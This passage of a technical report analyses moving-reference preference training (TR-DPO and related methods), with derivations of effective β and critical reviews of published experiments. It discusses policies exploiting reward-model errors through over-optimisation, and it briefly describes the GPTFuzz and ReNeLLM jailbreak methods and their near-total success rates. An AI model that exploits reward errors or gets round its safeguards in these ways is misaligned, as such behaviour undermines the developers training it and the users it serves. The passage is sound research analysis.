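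The reward model from the start of the report scored C three points too high. With that reward and β = 1, three rounds raise C's probability from 0.01 to 0.17, then 0.80, then 0.99. Two rounds at β = 1 give the same probability as one round at β = 0.5. Moving the reference does not correct the reward, so the policy exploits the same error again in each round.

DPO infers the reward from the labels, with a similar result. If 80% of judges prefer y_w, a converged round sets β·m to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Each further round on the same labels adds another 1.39. After four rounds, β times the margin from the initial reference is 5.55, which a single round would reach only if 99.6% of judges preferred y_w. If the labels are unanimous, no round has a finite optimum, and the result depends on when each round stops.

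With IPO, each round adds 1/(2β) to the margin, so after k rounds the margin relative to the initial reference is k/(2β). The table uses β = 0.1.

| Rounds completed | Target from the current reference, in nats | Margin from the initial reference, in nats | β that gives the same margin with a frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.025 |

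At a margin of 5 nats, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is 148 times what it was under the initial reference. At 20 nats, it is about 485 million times. IPO's fixed target is meant to stop margins from growing indefinitely, but it no longer does so when the reference moves.

Partial updates lower the effective β more slowly than full updates. If the reference moves a fraction α of the way to the policy after each converged round, and log-probabilities mix in the same proportion as the weights, k rounds correspond to dividing β by 1 + (k − 1)·α. For α = 0.6 and k = 4, the divisor is 2.8, compared with 4 for full updates.

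As k grows, β/k approaches zero and the restraint from the initial reference disappears. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between keeping the initial reference, which optimises reward minus a penalty, and replacing it at every iteration, which optimises reward alone. In their experiments, replacing it worked better on test problems similar to the training data, though they expect a stronger penalty to limit overfitting and forgetting on other tasks. Their policy generates new solutions at each iteration to mathematics problems whose final answers can be checked. Pursuing reward alone is much riskier when the reward comes from a fixed set of noisy preferences.

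### How real training can depart from the ideal

In the ideal case, then, lowering β could produce any policy that TR methods reach. Any advantage they have over a lower β must come from incomplete optimisation, finite data or how training generalises to responses outside the preference pairs.

Incomplete optimisation can make a large difference. Suppose one pair is trained alone by plain gradient descent, and its margin grows at a rate proportional to the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. Suppose also that at β = 0.1 the margin would grow by 40 nats over the run if the weight stayed at ½.

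| Training run | Final margin from the initial reference, in nats |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference, β = 0.1 | 19.5 |
| Four equal rounds with hard updates, β = 0.1 | 31.7 |
| Reference copied after every step, β = 0.1 | 40 |
| Frozen reference, β = 0.025 | 9.4 |
| Frozen reference, β = 0.025, learning rate four times as high | 31.7 |

At the same learning rate, a single run at β = 0.025 moves the policy much less than four rounds at β = 0.1, although both have the same ideal optimum. Quadrupling the single run's learning rate removes the difference completely, even though neither has converged. In this simple model, k equal rounds at β always match a single run at β/k with k times the learning rate.

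Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same learning rate for the baselines and the TR methods. Adam partly compensates for the smaller gradients at low β, so the mismatch in their runs was probably milder than in the table. Still, a comparison that varies only β cannot show whether a method does better because it trains in a better direction or because it trains faster. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention changing β during training as an alternative. Lowering it to β/2, β/3 and so on at the steps where a TR run would copy the policy into the reference would produce the same sequence of ideal optima without resetting any margin, which would help isolate the reset's effect.

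The data also depart from the ideal. These experiments lasted one epoch, so no pair appears in two rounds and each round infers the reward from different pairs. Random labelling errors partly cancel across rounds, but they would also cancel in a single run at β/k on all the data. Errors common to the whole dataset, such as a preference for long answers, push the policy the same way in every round. The reset changes the weight of pairs that resemble earlier ones. With a frozen reference, a new pair gets a low weight if previous training has already widened its margin. After a reset it gets a weight of ½, as if the policy had learned nothing from similar pairs.

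The remaining possibility is that moving the reference changes how the model generalises. The loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the pairs, so two runs with identical final margins could still differ on those responses if they took different routes through parameter space. Neither update rule is designed to choose a safer route, so the only way to tell whether one does is to assess the quality of sampled responses.

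### What TRPO guarantees and TR-DPO does not

The name "trust region" suggests a more definite protection. Schulman and colleagues introduced Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) in 2015 to deal with a common difficulty in reinforcement learning. Data collected by the current policy can be used to estimate how well a changed policy would perform, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the two policies move apart. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates their bound:

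J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C·KL_max(π_old, π_new)

J is the policy's true average return, L is the estimate from the old policy's data, KL_max is the largest divergence in any state, and C is a constant. When the two policies are the same, the right-hand side equals J(π_old), so any new policy that raises the right-hand side above J(π_old) has a higher true return than the old policy.

TRPO itself uses an approximation, maximising L subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) specifies that the average is over states visited by the current policy, and it bounds the worst-case performance loss from a step in terms of δ. According to *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), limiting the size of updates also makes it safer to reuse each batch of data.

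TR-DPO has no such δ. β and τ influence how far the policy moves between updates, but the algorithm never measures that distance or rejects a step that is too large. The loss doesn't limit the distance either. In the three-response example, policies at 0.15 and 1.07 nats from the reference had the same loss.

TRPO also differs in collecting new data around each new policy, where its estimate needs to be accurate. TR-DPO keeps the original pairs while the reference moves away from the model that produced them, so its later rounds are centred on policies whose typical responses nobody has compared. TR-DPO has no counterpart to TRPO's bound on J, so a step that lowers its loss may make the responses worse.

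Established trust-region methods also fall short of the theory, so their contrast with TR-DPO should not be overstated. *Mirror Learning* (2022) describes TRPO as a heuristic approximation, because the maximum KL divergence is intractable in large problems. It adds that PPO does not really constrain the size of an update, yet stabilises training on a wide variety of tasks. *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (2023) notes that such methods limit the KL divergence only approximately, and proposes an algorithm that enforces the limit at every update. TR-DPO may also work without a guarantee, but the evidence for it would then have to come from experiments.

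Mirror descent provides a looser connection to trust regions. This optimisation method repeatedly improves a linear approximation of the objective while penalising distance from the previous point. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a KL-penalised step from the policy that collected the data as one iteration of mirror descent, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows the same for a version of PPO with a KL penalty. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) reports that some researchers call such updates "exact TRPO". A TR-DPO round would fit this description if training solved it exactly and the penalty covered all responses.

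With only a few responses per prompt, the connection is weaker. *ADPO* (2025) presents a preference-training method that can use the previous policy as the reference, and interprets this as a trust region that controls the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. But the divergence covers only the group of responses being compared, and it does not change when all their log-probabilities shift by the same amount. For example, if the group is A and B, the probabilities of A, B and all other responses could go from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.003, 0.001, 0.996), and the measured divergence would be zero because A is still three times as likely as B.

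### Small steps and total drift

Even an enforced limit on every round would not keep the policy near the initial reference. Suppose that each round could move the policy by at most 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality converts this into total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence between the policy and its current reference is at most 0.02 nats in each round, Pinsker's inequality limits their total-variation distance to 0.1. By the triangle inequality, the policy after n rounds is within 0.1·n of the initial reference. After ten rounds this bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, so it no longer excludes any policy.

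Drift on that scale is possible in practice as well as in theory. If C starts at 0.01 and rises as far as a limit of 0.02 nats per round allows, while A and B keep their relative proportions, C's probability is 0.036, 0.078, 0.14 and 0.21 after the first four rounds and 0.77 after ten. The policy is then 3.0 nats from the initial reference, about 15 times the sum of the divergences from the ten rounds.

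Some reinforcement-learning methods limit local and total drift separately. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, clips probability ratios to limit each step away from the policy that generated the samples, and adds a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ETR*). TR-DPO uses its only reference for the local comparison, so it no longer compares the policy with the initial model.

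A method can keep both anchors without much extra machinery. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which describes an online method, shows that a KL penalty to the initial reference plus another to the current policy equals a single penalty to a mixture of the two, apart from a constant. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses an update of this kind. For a single response and a fixed reward, it takes the form

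π_(t+1) ∝ π₀^(β·η)·π_t^(1−β·η)·exp(η·r)

where η is a step size. Repeating the update leads to π₀·exp(r/β), up to the normaliser, which is the optimum of one round with a frozen reference. In the example with the mistaken reward model, at β = 1 and η = 0.5, C's probability rises to 0.04, 0.09 and 0.12 in the first three rounds and never exceeds 0.17. With hard updates at the same β, it reached 0.99 by the third round.

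TR-DPO's soft update also mixes two models, but it never mixes the initial model back in, so that model's share of the reference's weights falls to about 1% after five updates at α = 0.6.

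## What the experiments with moving references found

Most of the evidence for moving the reference comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who compared the TR methods with DPO, IPO and KTO on a toy problem, Pythia models and Llama-3-8B. The TR models usually did better, but some update schedules made them much worse, and several of the published gains are hard to trace to the updates.

### The toy problem

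They began with Rafailov and colleagues' 27-sequence problem. They trained the small network for 50 epochs on the demonstrations and for 200 epochs on the single preference pair. The soft updates used α = 0.6 and the hard updates used τ = 8, so the reference changed 25 times in a hard-update run. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds.

In the toy problem, DPO and IPO made sequences outside the preference pair more likely, while TR-DPO and TR-IPO made them less likely and the chosen sequence more likely. KTO showed no over-optimisation even with a frozen reference. It made the chosen sequence more likely whether or not the reference was updated, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer TR-KTO to KTO.

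The result for DPO is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment can't separate a safer direction from faster progress. With only one pair, the reference affects the gradient's length but not its direction. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, DPO and TR-DPO therefore follow the same path through the network's parameters. TR-DPO gets further in 200 steps because the weight on its gradient keeps returning to about ½, but DPO could reach the same point with more steps or a higher learning rate. An optimiser like Adam would make the two paths differ somewhat. With many pairs, updating the reference can also change the gradient's direction, so the larger experiments are a better test.

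### Dialogue and summaries with Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on the preferred responses in HH and TL;DR. They then trained each model with the three base methods and their TR versions, using β = 0.05 for DPO and KTO and 0.01 for IPO. GPT-4 compared each TR model's answers with those of the base method on 500 test prompts, and could declare a tie. The table shows the TR model's wins and losses as percentages, with α = 0.6 for soft updates and τ = 512 for hard ones.

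| Method and size | HH, soft | HH, hard | TL;DR, soft | TL;DR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| TR-DPO 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| TR-DPO 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |
| TR-IPO 2.8B | 43.2 / 34.4 | 45.4 / 32.2 | 43.2 / 45.4 | 45.8 / 44.6 |
| TR-IPO 6.9B | 39.0 / 37.8 | 41.0 / 38.8 | 39.2 / 48.2 | 52.5 / 38.2 |
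| TR-IPO 12B | 34.2 / 35.8 | 36.0 / 36.4 | 39.4 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 38.2 |
| TR-KTO 2.8B | 37.4 / 34.4 | 40.4 / 33.6 | 46.2 / 42.2 | 45.0 / 38.6 |
| TR-KTO 6.9B | 36.6 / 37.0 | 35.8 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 40.2 | 50.8 / 35.8 |
| TR-KTO 12B | 37.6 / 34.2 | 40.8 / 32.0 | 41.8 / 41.6 | 50.8 / 34.2 |

Models with hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 cases, while those with soft updates did so in only 10. At 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO with soft updates lost to DPO on both datasets. The paper's introduction highlights improvements of 8.4%, 14.3% and 15% for this model size on TL;DR, which are wins minus losses for the hard updates. Two of the three corresponding soft-update models lost to DPO.

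With 500 comparisons, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper also reports two different results for one setting, the 2.8-billion-parameter TR-DPO model with τ = 512 on HH. It won by 39.8% to 36.8% in the main table and by 41.8% to 34.2% in the comparison of update settings.

The significance tests also overstate the evidence. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained using TR-DPO with α = 0.6, the reported p-values are 0.0007 on HH and 0.049 on TL;DR. These values match a test that treats wins and losses as independent samples of 500, but they aren't independent, because every comparison that TR-DPO wins is one that DPO loses. A sign test avoids this mistake by leaving out ties and calculating how often a fair coin would give at least as many wins. TR-DPO won 212 of 374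 untied comparisons on HH, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, and 233 of 439 on TL;DR, which gives about 0.11. The paper also tests a dozen or so settings on each dataset, so an occasional low p-value is likely even if the updates do nothing.

The most consistent gains came from hard updates on TL;DR, which beat the baseline in eight of nine comparisons, by as much as 16.6 points for the largest TR-KTO model. These gains are also the hardest to explain, because the published settings imply only one update in a TL;DR run at τ = 512, and it should come too late to have much effect. Either the runs were longer than those settings imply, or something other than the update caused the difference between the TR models and their baselines.

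The paper includes one sample prompt from each dataset. When a user asked whether staff take blood pressure before a blood donation, the 2.8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, IPO and KTO all answered no. Five of the six TR models correctly answered yes. In the summarisation example, however, TR-IPO with hard updates copied about 70 words of the post verbatim.

### General chat with Llama-3-8B

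Gorbatovski and colleagues found the largest gains with Llama-3-8B, which they trained from two starting points. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct setting, they started from Meta's finished chat model. The chat model wrote eight responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and worst as a pair.

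They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4. The table gives win rates as percentages, with α = 0.8 for soft updates and τ = 32 for hard updates. "LC" marks scores corrected for answer length.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
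|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
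| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 30.9 |

In the Base setting, moving the reference added more than 9 points to DPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and doubled IPO's. Gains on Arena-Hard were smaller, between 1.6 and 5.4 points. In the Instruct setting, TR-DPO added about 9 points to the raw AlpacaEval 2 score but only about 3 to the length-controlled score, which suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the hard-update model scored slightly below DPO.

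Gorbatovski and colleagues took their baseline scores for DPO, IPO and KTO from the 2024 paper in which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced SimPO, a preference-training method without a reference policy, and copied that paper's set-up for their own models. Small differences in code or data can shift such scores by several points. Their own runs with a mixing weight of α = 0.1 offer a partial check, because in the Pythia experiments that weight produced models that had drifted only slightly further than DPO's. On Llama-3-8B Base, TR-DPO scored 17.2% and TR-IPO 15.1% with this weight, close to their baselines. TR-KTO scored 18.0%, nearly 4 points above the KTO baseline, which may therefore be too low.

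The main result comes from AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark used to compare settings. TR-DPO's score of 27.3% is the best from eight values of α, which controls the soft update, and its score of 27.7% is the best from five values of τ. If all eight soft-update settings were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate it by about 1.1 points, given the reported standard deviation of 0.8. This is far too little to explain a gain of 9 points, and neighbouring settings also clearly beat DPO. But the standard deviation reflects the benchmark's sample of prompts, not the variation between training runs, which the paper does not report for these models.

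### Quality at equal drift

A higher win rate does not show that a TR model resists over-optimisation, because the model may only have drifted to a better point on the same curve of win rate against distance from the initial reference. At β = 0.05, the TR-DPO models with the recommended settings were more than twice as far from that reference as the DPO model. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore compared the methods at equal drift, which is the most important experiment in the paper.

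The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH at several values of β and measured each policy's KL divergence from the initial reference over the full test set. GPT-4 then rated the responses to 150 provocative test prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. When the divergence was small, all methods had similar average scores. As it grew, the scores for DPO, IPO and KTO began to fall earlier than those for their TR versions, which reached higher peaks.

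The TR models also scored higher at equal diversity, which the researchers measured with Self-BLEU, an index of how similar a model's outputs are to one another. A bias towards long answers probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because TR-DPO models generally produced shorter texts than DPO models at similar drift. The one exception was α = 0.6 with β = 0.01, where the model repeated words.

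In these results, the TR methods tolerate drift from the initial model rather than prevent it. At a given β, moving the reference increases drift, and the TR models reach their best scores at higher KL divergences than the base methods. The authors acknowledge this and argue that drift is harmless if quality improves. That is reasonable when the ratings cover everything a developer cares about. If the initial model has valuable behaviour that neither the preference data nor the judge covers, the developer may need to keep drift low, and at low drift the TR methods had little or no advantage.

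Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that TR-DPO and DPO policies assigned to the responses in the data. They chose β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and β = 0.01 for DPO, which gave the two policies the same KL divergence, though DPO's ratings were clearly lower. Both chosen and rejected responses kept higher log-probabilities under TR-DPO. The researchers infer that TR-DPO had moved less probability to out-of-distribution responses, and that preventing that shift matters more than making rejected responses unlikely.

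The inference is indirect, because the likelihood of the recorded responses is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's other outputs.

The choice of β makes this comparison more informative than the paper points out. On HH, τ = 512 gives two updates, so there are three rounds of training. If every round reached its optimum with the same reward, three rounds at β = 0.03 would end at the same policy as DPO at β = 0.01. The measured drift was about equal, but DPO's quality was lower. This is the paper's best evidence that a moving reference does more than lower the effective β. It does not establish the cause of the difference, because pair weights shrank at different rates in the two runs, and DPO might have matched that quality with a different learning rate.

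The test has other gaps. The paper does not specify whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse, and the researchers tested only one model size on one dataset. They did not repeat the test for Llama-3-8B, where the benchmark gains were largest, so some of those gains could come from more drift rather than from resistance to over-optimisation.

### Sensitivity to the update schedule

The best update settings for Llama-3-8B were among the worst for Pythia. The table shows TR-DPO's wins and losses against DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, from Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of update settings, and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B Base.

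| Setting | Pythia on HH | Pythia on TL;DR | Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 40.0 / 37.8 | 41.2 / 48.6 | 17.2 |
| α = 0.4 | 41.4 / 36.0 | 44.4 / 44.0 | 19.4 |
| α = 0.6 | 42.4 / 32.4 | 46.6 / 41.2 | 23.0 |
| α = 0.8 | 39.2 / 41.6 | 19.0 / 75.4 | 27.3 |
| τ = 32 | not reported | not reported | 27.7 |
| τ = 64 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 30.4 / 59.6 | 24.3 |
| τ = 128 | 39.8 / 40.0 | 36.8 / 49.8 | 21.7 |
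| τ = 256 | 41.0 / 35.0 | 42.4 / 44.8 | 20.3 |
| τ = 512 | 41.8 / 34.2 | 47.4 / 42.0 | not reported |

With α = 0.8, TR-DPO had one of its best scores on Llama-3-8B but lost three-quarters of its comparisons on TL;DR. With an update interval of τ = 64, it lost by 51.0% to 29.6% on HH, although the same interval gave Llama-3-8B a 6-point gain over DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues left the unstable settings, α = 0.9 and τ below 16, out of their tables.

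They treat this sensitivity as an opportunity for tuning. But each setting needs a full training run and an evaluation of sampled responses, since you can't tell from the loss which schedule is better. A poor choice can also leave the model worse than one trained with DPO. If a developer tries 13 schedules for TR-DPO, a fair comparison would give DPO a similar budget for tuning β and the learning rate.

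TR-KTO appears even more fragile. On HH, it lost to KTO by 86.0% to 6.0% at α = 0.8 and by 88.0% to 2.6% at τ = 64. But the results at other values of α suggest that the schedule was not the only problem. TR-KTO lost about 76–79% of comparisons with α between 0.1 and 0.3, was roughly level with KTO between 0.4 and 0.6, and lost 75.2% at 0.7.

At τ = 1,024, it lost by 79.0% to 11.8%. That setting updates the reference only once on HH, with 232 of about 1,256 steps left. If the learning rate declines to zero, those steps make up less than 4% of the sum of all learning rates. Such a late update should have little effect, so a failed run or a mismatch in some other setting more likely explains the poor result.

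On Llama-3-8B, TR-KTO's results vary more smoothly with τ. Its length-controlled score was 11.8% at τ = 16, 16.5% at τ = 32 and just over 20% at all three longer intervals. So KTO seems to need less frequent reference updates than DPO or IPO, and the main results, which use the same schedule for all three, understate what TR-KTO can achieve.

### Knowledge and jailbreaks

More drift could erase abilities that a chat benchmark does not test. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked with MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the Base setting, the initial model scored 64.8 on average and every trained model scored about 71. In the Instruct setting, the average rose from 74.7 to between 75.2 and 76.1. Each TR model was within 0.9 points of its base method, so the extra drift had little effect on overall performance.

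The Instruct results are the most relevant to developers whose initial model is already well aligned. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam across many subjects, the Instruct model scored 44.9% before preference training. All nine trained versions scored lower, between 38.4% and 41.6%, and moving the reference did not prevent the drop.

Results in mathematics were mixed. Across both settings, the TR models scored below their base method in 10 of 12 comparisons on MATH, a set of competition problems, but above it in 9 of 12 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The authors also discuss declines on GPQA and WinoGrande, but every score on those two tests is 0%, 25% or 50%. That would happen if MixEval contained only about four questions from each, and a fall from 50% to 25% would then mean one more wrong answer.

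Gorbatovski and colleagues tested safety with two automated jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model answer harmful requests. GPTFuzz repeatedly alters known jailbreak templates and keeps those that work. ReNeLLM rewrites a harmful request and embeds it in another task. GPTFuzz's best template worked on 94% to 99% of the test questions for every model, and ReNeLLM succeeded every time. The researchers conclude that moving the reference does not make a model more resistant to jailbreaks.

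The experiment can't show whether moving the reference makes a model less resistant to attacks, because the attacks also succeeded almost every time against the models trained with a frozen reference. There is also no result for the initial model, so the experiment can't measure any harm from preference training itself. The TR-KTO settings used, α = 0.6 and τ = 256, are the best ones for Llama-3-8B Base, which suggests that the attacks targeted models from the Base setting. If so, the experiment did not involve a safety-trained initial model.

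Some evidence points the other way. In the ratings of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on provocative prompts, TR-DPO scored higher than DPO on both harmlessness and helpfulness. But that model began without the safety training of a finished chat model. The paper does not measure how often a well-aligned model refuses harmful requests before and after training, which a developer starting from such a model would want to know.

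Razin and colleagues found that ordinary DPO more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts. Under TR-DPO, a policy that had begun to refuse less would become the new reference, so later training would compare the policy with a model that already refused less. It is not known whether this makes the decline worse, but a developer should test for it before using TR-DPO on such a model.

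### Independent tests

Other researchers have since used TR-DPO as a baseline. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared it on UltraFeedback with DPO and several newer methods, including their own, HyPO. The table gives each method's win rates in per cent.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (LC), DPO | AlpacaEval 2 (LC), TR-DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TR-DPO |
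|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 15.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

TR-DPO beat DPO in every column, which is useful support because Yuan, Yu and colleagues had no stake in TR-DPO. HyPO scored higher still in all four settings. TR-DPO's gains on Mistral-7B were only 1.4 to 2.8 points. DPO's score on Llama-3-8B Base was 6 points higher than the one Gorbatovski and colleagues had borrowed, which confirms that the choice of baseline matters. In the Instruct setting for Llama-3-8B, TR-DPO gained 5.8 points after the length correction and only 1.4 before it, the reverse of the original pattern. The effect on answer length therefore seems to depend on details of the training.

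The tuning in this comparison may not have suited TR-DPO. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method and kept the configuration with the lowest validation loss. This loss is a poor guide to output quality even with a frozen reference. When the reference moves, the loss also changes with the distance between policy and reference, so a low value may only mean that the reference has not moved recently. The search they describe does not cover α or τ, which had large effects in the original experiments.

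They cite the original TR-DPO paper and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) for the view that updating the reference helps reduce over-optimisation. Their own comparison neither confirms nor refutes that explanation, because it reports final benchmark scores and not quality at equal drift. A TR-DPO model could score higher simply because it had moved further in a useful direction.

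GPT-4 judged all the chat comparisons so far, including those in the original paper, where the researchers question whether automatic evaluation is suitable for this purpose. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, tested models on questions with known answers. TUR-DPO changes the DPO loss to reward well-structured reasoning and give less weight to uncertain pairs. In a separate comparison, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with either a frozen reference or one that follows the policy as a moving average.

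| Task | Reference | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Frozen | 62.4% | 0.094 |
| GSM8K | Moving average | 62.8% | 0.087 |
| Open-domain questions | Frozen | 44.7% | 0.102 |
| Open-domain questions | Moving average | 45.1% | 0.096 |

The moving reference added 0.4 percentage points on each task. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that is about five more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also fell slightly. Abas and colleagues recommend the moving average but describe the frozen reference as competitive.

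Their update keeps 99.5% of the old reference at each step, so α = 0.005. If the policy moved at a constant speed, the reference would eventually trail it by 199 steps. That is much further than at α = 0.6, but close to the average gap with a hard update every 400 steps, so the schedule is not unusually slow compared with the original experiments. The small effect may have other causes. TUR-DPO already gives less weight to unreliable pairs, which could leave less for a moving reference to correct, and solving mathematical problems correctly is a different goal from producing answers that a judge prefers.

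*Pre-DPO* and *TPMM-DPO* raise concerns about moving the reference, though neither tests TR-DPO. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that frequent updates could weaken the reference's restraint on the policy and make the weights of different pairs more similar. This fits the poor results of frequent updates on Pythia, but not the success of τ = 32 on Llama-3-8B. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) considers iterative DPO, in which the policy from each training round becomes the next reference. If noisy labels have distorted that policy, the distortion enters the next objective and may grow over later rounds. An experiment could test this by adding a known share of wrong labels and comparing frozen and moving references at equal drift.

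The models in the original experiments are also small and old by current standards. Pythia dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. Larger Pythia models were less prone to over-optimisation under ordinary DPO, so a moving reference may help less at the scale of today's leading models. In the Pythia experiments with hard updates, the benefit did not clearly decline between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, but this range is too narrow, and the comparisons too noisy, to predict the benefit in a much larger model.

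## Choosing, correcting or removing the reference

Developers can also change the reference's effect without updating it during a run. They can choose a different reference, override it on some pairs, drop it, or vary β. These methods all train only on recorded pairs, so they can affect responses outside those pairs only indirectly.

### Training twice with Pre-DPO

Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, trains the same initial model twice on the same data. The first run uses DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the initial model and uses DPO, with the model from the first run as a frozen "guiding" reference.

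Pre-DPO uses the reference to change each pair's weight, σ(−β·m), where the relative margin m depends on the reference. In ordinary DPO every pair starts with a weight of ½, but in Pre-DPO's second run the policy and the reference already differ at the start. Suppose β = 0.1, and the first run widened one pair's margin by 15 nats and narrowed another's by 15. The second run then starts with relative margins of −15 and 15, and weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Training therefore gives more weight to the pair that the first run could learn than to the other, which may have a wrong label or conflict with the rest of the data. When the policy's margin on the first pair matches the reference's, the pair's weight is still ½, whereas ordinary DPO would have reduced it to 0.18 by then.

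A hard update at the end of the first run would install the same reference but continue training from the trained policy. Pre-DPO does not continue from that policy, so the second run does not inherit any probability that the first run moved onto unseen responses. The second run could still repeat the mistake, however, and the guiding reference can pass on its own errors. If the first run learned to favour long answers, pairs with a longer chosen response will get more weight in the second.

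The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO beat the method that produced its guide in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, it beat that method in seven of eight. Answers did not become much longer.

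Because Pre-DPO trains twice, Pan and colleagues also ran DPO for two epochs. On Llama-3.2-3B Base, this scored 11.0 and Pre-DPO scored 12.5. On the Instruct model, two epochs of DPO scored 35.2, lower than one epoch, and Pre-DPO scored 39.3. Extra training alone therefore does not explain the gain. However, the comparison matches only the final runs, not the tuning before them. Pan and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate separately for each stage of Pre-DPO, so a developer who follows them has to run two searches.

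Another experiment split UltraFeedback into halves, A and B, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one half at a time, using a guiding reference model trained on either the same half or the other.

| Training data | Initial model as reference | Guide trained on A | Guide trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

The guide trained on the same pairs did better both times than the guide trained on the other half, as the weighting account predicts. If the guide helped by passing on knowledge from extra data, the guide trained on the other half should have done better. But the differences were only 1.0 and 0.3 points, and on half B neither guide made much difference.

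Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same procedure in 2024, with less success. They took their best DPO-trained Mistral-7B, which scored 16.24, and used it as the reference for training the original Mistral-7B again. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1, but between 14.8 and 15.2, below its reference, at the four other values of β. Pan and colleagues' gains may therefore depend on careful tuning. They report win rates, answer lengths and pair weights but no measure of drift, so it is unclear whether Pre-DPO delays over-optimisation or trains more efficiently.

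### Stronger references from other models

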